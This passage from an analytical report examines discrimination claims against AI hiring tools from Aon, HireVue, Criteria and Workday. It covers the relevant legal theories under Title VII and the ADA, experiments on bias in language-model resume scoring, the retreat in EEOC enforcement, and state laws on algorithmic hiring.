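Other parts of the suit are weaker. Jones alleges that MarketStar often rejects low scorers before anyone reads their resumes. But he had interviews with a recruiter and sales staff after taking the tests, and he says they went well, so he will have to show that his scores counted against him later. His lawyers also note that the average score of Black test-takers was less than four-fifths of the top group's average. The four-fifths rule compares selection rates, not average scores, so this calculation does not show a violation.

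### A video interview at Intuit

The second dispute involves D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who worked five tax seasons at Intuit, the company behind TurboTax, and earned a bonus every year. By the end she was helping to lead a team of about 400 tax associates, which was similar to the work of the seasonal manager job she applied for in 2024. Intuit had her record answers on a video platform made by HireVue and then rejected her.

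In March 2025, the ACLU, its Colorado affiliate, the legal nonprofit Public Justice and the law firm Eisenberg & Baum took D.K.'s case to the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC, according to Public Justice's *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025) and later reporting. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) explains that HireVue's software can transcribe an answer, interpret the transcript with a language model and score it for job skills. It cites a study in which several speech-recognition systems got half the words wrong, on average, for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, ten times the error rate for other people.

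Intuit's monitoring software had already marked D.K. down for departing from customer-service scripts because it misinterpreted her deaf accent, and Intuit responded by taking her off the phones. After the rejection, she received an email advising her to give more concise answers and "practice active listening".

Both companies deny the claims. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

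Friedman's denial is central to the case because the ACLU describes what HireVue's platform can do but offers little evidence that the software scored this interview. D.K. believed the feedback was automated because of the return address and the generic wording. If people alone assessed her answers, the research on speech recognition doesn't explain why she lost the promotion. Intuit and HireVue have the records that would show how the interview was scored.

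D.K.'s complaint about captions does not depend on AI. She asked Intuit for a human captioner because she knew that parts of the interview had no subtitles. Intuit told her she could turn subtitles on in the software, but she found no such option and had to rely on her browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes.

According to Fisher Phillips in *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny* (2025), the agencies investigate first and may try to settle the matter, but D.K. can also ask for permission to sue. Public Justice's case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, lists no decision.

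### Criteria's test of emotional intelligence

On October 6, 2026, the ACLU and its Northern California affiliate asked the California Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation. Their request mainly concerns Emotify, which Criteria sells as a measure of emotional intelligence. Applicants match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. The ACLU (2026) argues that this task closely resembles clinical tests for autism and may screen out autistic people who could do the job well.

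Clinicians use tasks of this kind. In its Aon filing, the ACLU described one called Reading the Mind in the Eyes, in which people judge emotions from photographs of the eye region. An employer could argue that reading faces is part of a job that involves calming distressed patients, but that argument is much harder to make for a bookkeeping job.

The ACLU's announcement gives no scores or pass rates for autistic applicants and includes no reply from Criteria. It also raises concerns about race and sex discrimination in Criteria's other products, including a cognitive test and an AI video interview. The ACLU made the request two months ago, and its first aim is to get an investigation opened.

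Commenting on disability law, Akselrod said giving applicants a test so close to a diagnostic tool is "patently unlawful in the early stages of a hiring process". The ACLU was more careful elsewhere in the same announcement, writing that Emotify's use "could violate" state and federal law.

### Which claims need disparate impact

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bars employers from asking disability-related questions or requiring medical examinations before making a job offer. At that stage they may ask only whether an applicant can perform job-related tasks. Unlike in a disparate-impact claim, the applicant does not need to compare groups, and the employer cannot defend a forbidden question by proving that the answers predict performance. The three disputes involve this rule together with several others.

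| Legal theory | What the claimant must show | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact by race (Title VII) | The tool causes a gap between racial groups | Jones's suit; Intuit and HireVue |
| Screening out (ADA) | The test excludes, or tends to exclude, disabled people | Jones's suit; Intuit and HireVue |
| Medical inquiry (ADA and California law) | The test asks about or reveals a disability before a job offer | Jones's suit; Criteria |
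| Failure to accommodate (ADA) | The employer refused a reasonable adjustment | Intuit and HireVue |
| Deceptive marketing (FTC Act) | The vendor misled its customers | ACLU's FTC complaint about Aon |

Ending disparate-impact liability would not affect the medical-inquiry claim against Criteria. The difficult question for that claim is when a personality test becomes a medical one. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), the federal appeals court whose territory includes Illinois ruled that an employer had given a medical examination when it used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a test designed partly to reveal mental illness, even though the employer said it was interested only in personality traits. The ruling should help Jones, whose case is in the same territory. But the Minnesota inventory was a clinical instrument, while Emotify and ADEPT-15 only resemble one. Jones's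 best answer is that Aon drew some of its test statements from the NEO Personality Inventory, which both employers and clinicians use.

The screening-out rule is closer to disparate impact because it also concerns a test's effects and requires no bad motive. It can be easier to use, since a single applicant can show that a test excluded them because of a disability. The employer's defense is also narrower. According to the ACLU, the employer must tie the test to the job's essential duties and show that no reasonable accommodation would have allowed the applicant to perform those duties. Officials might apply the April 2025 order to this rule too, but applicants could still sue.

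When Akselrod explained the risk to employers in 2024, she put disability law first. She told Cullen that personality tests expose them to "a high risk of liability under the ADA" because the tests tend to screen people out and can turn into medical inquiries.

Without disparate impact, the ACLU would lose most of its case on race. Aon's figures show a racial gap on gridChallenge, but they are not evidence that Aon or MarketStar wanted one. Jones also alleges intentional race discrimination but offers little to support it beyond the employer's continued use of the tests. D.K.'s Title VII claim is a single sentence alleging disparate impact "upon information and belief", which means the claimant believes it but cannot yet prove it. Losing most of the race case would be a serious loss for Akselrod, who works in a racial justice program, even though most of the disability claims would remain.

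In its FTC complaint, the ACLU argued that selling discriminatory tests was unfair and that calling them "bias-free" was deceptive. The FTC gave up discrimination claims under Section 5 in August 2026, so the unfairness argument has little chance there. The deception argument requires only proof that the marketing was misleading.

### Experiments on resumes and interviews

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five AI models score about 361,000 resumes for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned names that signaled race and gender. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. They gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications and gave Black men lower scores. An and colleagues estimated that these differences would change the chance of being hired by about one to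 three percentage points.

A gap of that size would usually pass the four-fifths rule, though a plaintiff with data on enough applicants could still show that it was not due to chance.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) found bias in a different direction in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several models with downloadable weights. Simple instructions not to discriminate seemed to work until the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, its culture and an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, and where bias appeared, it favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. This would still be discrimination, since Title VII also protects white men, but it is evidence against assuming that language models simply reproduce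 historical bias against Black people and women.

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) report an experiment in which a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 real job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers and 18% more people starting work, and 17% more of the applicants were still employed after 30 days. The experiment is good evidence that AI can ask questions well, but human recruiters judged the answers in every case, so it did not test whether AI scores people fairly.

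The two resume experiments also leave out much of what disparate impact covers. They hold qualifications constant and change only the name, so they detect whether a model reacts to race or gender itself. A disparate-impact case compares the actual applicants, whose resumes differ. A tool that rewards unpaid internships could give identical resumes the same score and still reject far more Black applicants than white ones. The experiments are also weak evidence about the products in the ACLU's complaints, because they tested general-purpose language models, which newer ones have since replaced, while Aon's and Criteria's products are mostly psychological tests. None of the three experiments measured how autistic or deaf applicants fare.

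### Who holds the missing data

Gerchick and Akselrod (2024), in *The Critical Role of Research in the Fight for Algorithmic Accountability*, ask researchers to study the products that employers buy. They write that researchers have examined big platforms such as LinkedIn and Facebook but have done very little work on the hundreds of lesser-known tools that evaluate applicants. Outside research was critical to their case against vidAssess-AI. They argue that more such research would show regulators and private lawyers where to look, and might persuade employers to stop buying a harmful product before anyone sues.

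Gerchick and Akselrod also admit that researchers, like applicants, have trouble getting data, because vendors and employers control it and usually do not share it. This lets those companies shape what outsiders can study. Gerchick and Akselrod suggest adapting the methods civil rights groups have long used to test landlords and employers, such as sending in matched pairs of applications. This would improve on giving resumes to a chatbot because it would test a tool in real use, but it would still miss disparities that come from real differences between applicants.

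To measure disparate impact, an investigator needs every applicant's score and group, the employer's cut-off and the final decisions. Judging business necessity also requires job-performance records. A vendor may have the scores while the employer has the rest. Disability data are especially scarce because employers generally cannot ask about disability before making an offer, which is one reason the ACLU bases its argument on the content of the test questions.

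Vendors also have little reason to publish what they know. The most useful number in the Aon dispute, the gap of 0.48 standard deviations, came from a manual on Aon's Norwegian support site. Aon disabled the link at some point after the ACLU filed its EEOC charges. Gerchick and Akselrod's team then published summaries of the three tools for other researchers, citing the ACLU's own FTC complaint for details that were no longer publicly available at the source.

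## What courts and states have done as federal enforcement receded

The EEOC seems never to have brought a disparate-impact lawsuit over an AI hiring tool. For *Disparate Impact Shift May Prevent EEOC Action On AI Bias*, Ottaway (2025) interviewed employment lawyers in May 2025 who knew of no such suit, even from the Biden years. The National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) reports that under Biden the agency published guidance and, in April 2024, filed a brief supporting the applicant in *Mobley v. Workday*. The federal retreat therefore ended investigations rather than a program of AI lawsuits.

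### The EEOC closes its disparate-impact charges

In a memo on September 15, 2025, the EEOC gave its offices until the end of the month to close pending charges that relied only on disparate impact. The Associated Press obtained the memo, and Carrier Management published the AP's report. People who had filed the charges would receive a notice that they could sue on their own. The agency also decided not to start or continue lawsuits based on disparate impact, according to the National Law Review's *Final Impact* (2025). It still accepts new charges and forwards them to employers, so workers can complete the step that Title VII requires before a lawsuit.

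Applicants lose a publicly funded investigation. Unlike a private lawyer, the EEOC can compel an employer to provide information early in the process. An investigator could ask for a tool's pass rates by race before the applicant had to decide whether a lawsuit was worth the money.

Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, sued to reverse the EEOC's policy. She had complained in 2023 that Amazon's delivery quotas left drivers no time to use a bathroom, and that this was harder on women. The EEOC interviewed her in January 2025 and closed her charge that September. A federal judge dismissed her suit on November 25, 2025, because she had not shown an injury that a court could remedy, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Wins Dismissal of Amazon Worker's Disparate Impact Lawsuit* (2025). A dismissal on that ground does not settle whether the policy is lawful. The law firm Duane Morris' *The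 EEOC Can Chart Its Own Path* (2025) predicts more challenges.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The main test of disparate-impact liability for AI discrimination is a private lawsuit. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring tools and was rejected each time. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that some rejections came within hours.

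Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, so Mobley first had to explain why employment law applied to it. Judge Rita Lin rejected his argument that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing indicated that it recruited candidates. As Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, she accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of advancing and rejecting candidates. Under this theory, a vendor would not be liable if an employer used its software like a spreadsheet, to sort applicants by criteria the employer had chosen itself.

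In May 2025, Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). The group, called a collective, covers people who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares a resume with the job posting and rates the match from "strong" to "low". Lin reasoned that whether such a system harms older applicants is a question with one answer for the whole group, even if employers rely on the system to different degrees. Kim and Eisler likewise argue that a scoring model is a single practice.

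The standard at this stage was low, and Lin allowed Workday to challenge the collective again after discovery. Workday had warned that the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people, but a little over 15,000 joined.

Lin made three more rulings against Workday in 2026:

- In March she held that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute, according to HR Dive.
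- On June 22 she allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, along with the disability claim of Jill Hughes, who has asthma and survived cancer. Hughes alleges that software can infer poor health from signs such as medical leave.
- In a decision reported on July 6, she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a timeline of the case.

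The age claim remains vulnerable on appeal. Two federal appeals courts held, in *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds* (2016) and *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), that the age statute's disparate-impact provision does not protect outside applicants. Neither decision binds Lin's court in California, but the disagreement could bring the question to the Supreme Court. The race claim does not have this problem because Title VII's disparate-impact provision covers applicants.

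The California ruling may be the most useful one for applicants in other states. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin found a sufficient link to California in the allegation that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. A 2023 decision of the state's supreme court also makes Workday directly liable for its own conduct as an agent, whether or not the employer is liable. A rejected applicant in Ohio could therefore use California law against a California vendor. Lin also removed a race claim by an Asian American plaintiff and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the tools on its own applicants, both of which the plaintiffs had added without her permission.

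None of these rulings decides whether Workday's software discriminates. A judge considering a request to dismiss a claim assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, which would include applicants without requiring them to sign up.

### Workday's defense

Workday denies discriminating and told Fortune (2025) that its tools are not trained to use, or even identify, characteristics such as race, age or disability. That answers a charge of intentional discrimination, which Lin had already dismissed, better than it answers a disparate-impact claim, because a model can produce a disparity through proxies for those characteristics.

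The company made stronger arguments on November 10, 2026, when it opposed the proposed classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings. Workday says two different companies built the three features the plaintiffs challenge and trained them on different data. It also says that each of its more than 11,500 customers decides which features to use and how to configure them, and that the customers' recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday says "there is no evidence" that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people who joined.

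If Lin agrees, the three features and their thousands of configurations could resemble the decisions of the many managers in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* more than a single practice.

Workday also says that the plaintiffs report the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. With complete data, comparing the two groups would be a good test. If the features hurt older applicants, the gap between older and younger applicants should be wider at the 112 employers, other things being equal. Individual accounts of rejection cannot show this difference, because most applications fail with or without AI. By the plaintiffs' figures, employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. Mobley's many rejections are also weak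 evidence, because they do not show how younger or white applicants with similar qualifications fared.

The plaintiffs' most serious problem is that their expert did not analyze age, which is missing from the data they obtained, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. In 2025, Lin expected that graduation years could often stand in for age. Workday's account comes from its own filings, and Lin has not ruled on it. She will hear both sides on March 9, 2027.

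### What states require applicants to prove

Several states judge hiring tools by their effects. California's regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, cover both disparate impact and disparate treatment. An Illinois amendment that took effect in January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI that "has the effect of" discriminating. New Jersey adopted disparate-impact regulations in December 2025, and New York wrote the doctrine into its Human Rights Law the same month. Texas chose the opposite approach in an AI law that also took effect in January 2026.

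| State | Standard | Features that matter for AI |
|---|---|---|
| California | Effect or intent | Vendors can be liable as agents; employers must keep records for four years; evidence of bias testing is relevant |
| Illinois | Effect | Employers must tell applicants that they use AI |
| New Jersey | Effect | The regulations address automated hiring tools |
| New York | Effect | The state rule covers employment practices generally; New York City separately requires bias audits |
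| Texas | Intent, under the AI law | A disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to prove intent |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Existing anti-discrimination law | Developers and employers share liability according to fault |

The intent standard in Texas's AI law applies only to the new claim that law created. The state's older employment statute has its own disparate-impact provision, and Title VII also applies in Texas. The National Law Review overlooks the older state statute when it concludes that a Texas employer whose tool produced discriminatory outcomes might face no liability under state law without proof of intent.

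Colorado replaced its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination before it took effect. That law would have required companies to use reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, is narrower and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines the covered technology broadly enough to include rankings and scores that only assist a decision. But developers and employers are liable for discrimination under existing law, and the bill gives individuals no new right to sue, according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. A vendor also cannot use a contract to make its customer pay for the vendor's own violation.

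Enforcement may start slowly, since Colorado's attorney general said the office would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains that this promise does not bind the office. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on the Chamber's behalf for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear.

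Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut employers have not been able to cite their use of AI as a defense to a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, Illinois and New York, defended disparate-impact liability. Their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* describes it as a "longstanding, constitutional tool" but states that the guidance creates no rights or obligations beyond existing law. For employers, the guidance is mainly useful as a warning that these states still intend to enforce the doctrine.

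### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

President Trump tried to limit state regulation of AI in an executive order in December 2025. He told the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court on the grounds that they unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful. He also sought to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considers onerous. He criticized Colorado's 2024 law in particular, arguing that a ban on algorithmic discrimination could force AI models to give false results to avoid disparities between groups.

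A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade a court that the Constitution, an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation overrides it. That will be difficult for hiring laws, because Title VII expressly preserves state employment discrimination laws unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids. The commerce argument has also been weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales even though most of the burden fell on out-of-state producers.

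The administration's best argument against state laws may be the exception in Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel argued in its June 2026 opinion that changing a neutral practice to alter the racial balance is intentional discrimination. If courts accepted that view, the government could argue that a state requiring such changes was requiring employers to violate Title VII. A state law that only required employers to prove their tests were job-related would be easier to defend.

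xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's 2024 law in April 2026, and the state suspended enforcement (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The legislature's replacement has removed much of what the order attacked. A ruling on the old law might therefore have little bearing on the effects-based rules in Illinois or California, which are part of those states' general civil rights laws.

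### The cost of proving a case

State laws keep the doctrine available, but the evidence for a case can be expensive. The lawyers Ottaway interviewed said that a disparate-impact case over AI needs experts in workplace psychology and data science, as well as hiring statistics and help in understanding the tool. Rachel See, a lawyer at Seyfarth Shaw who used to advise an EEOC commissioner on AI, said getting such a case to a jury is an "expensive proposition" that might strain even a large firm that represents workers. Adam Klein, who manages one such firm, Outten & Golden, agreed that complexity may explain why there has been so little litigation. He also thought cuts to the enforcement agencies' staff and budgets would do more damage than the April 2025 order.

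*Mobley* supports this objection. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she found the data privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected them and used the results to give legal advice. She also refused to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday has no legal right to obtain them on demand. Yet some of the companies the plaintiffs subpoenaed told them to ask Workday. Beeler ordered Workday to produce federal reports on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire, but those reports cannot show how the tools treated applicants at thousands of other companies.

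The plaintiffs caused some of the delay. In January 2026, Lin said the evidence suggested that their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360.

The privilege ruling also complicates Bains's argument that the threat of liability encourages developers to test for bias. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to test under their lawyers' direction to keep the data confidential. Applicants may still benefit if a company finds a problem and fixes it, but they may never see the evidence if the company does nothing. California gives employers a reason to be more open by letting them cite bias testing in their defense. A company that did so would probably have to disclose the results.

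Workday's own published analysis, *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight*, examines one of the challenged features using six months of applications for jobs at Workday in the New York City area. It covers only the five job profiles with the most applications, so it is not much use for judging the feature at other employers.

In another lawsuit, job seekers argue that the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a consumer law, entitles them to see and dispute the information the hiring platform Eightfold uses to evaluate them (Rumage, 2026, *These Job Seekers Say AI Unfairly Blocked Them From Work*). If they win, applicants could learn how the software assessed them and correct mistakes, but they would still need other people's results to prove a disparate impact.

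### Existing law or laws written for AI

Klein told Ottaway that he did not consider federal anti-discrimination law the best option for workers in AI cases. He expected them to rely on state laws "more tailored to AI itself". The ACLU has mostly used existing laws. It has brought charges under federal civil rights law, and in October 2026 it turned to California's civil rights agency over Criteria's tests. Akselrod has also supported new legislation, so she and Klein disagree mainly about which laws to use now.

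Laws written for AI have a poor record so far. New York City's audit law has been in force since 2023, but the city received only two complaints in two years. When state auditors checked 32 employers' websites, they found at least 17 possible violations that the city had missed, according to the National Law Review. Colorado repealed its first AI law before it took effect. By contrast, the surviving claims in *Mobley* all rely on general anti-discrimination statutes, the oldest from the 1960s.

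Klein is more persuasive about what those statutes lack. They do not require anyone to tell a rejected applicant that software was involved, and they did not get Mobley's expert the data needed to test the age claim. Illinois's notice requirement helps with the first problem, and California's record-keeping rule helps with the second if an applicant can get the records. Both states added these duties to civil rights laws that already allow claims based on effects. That combination is closer to what Akselrod has asked for than a stand-alone audit law or Title VII without EEOC enforcement.
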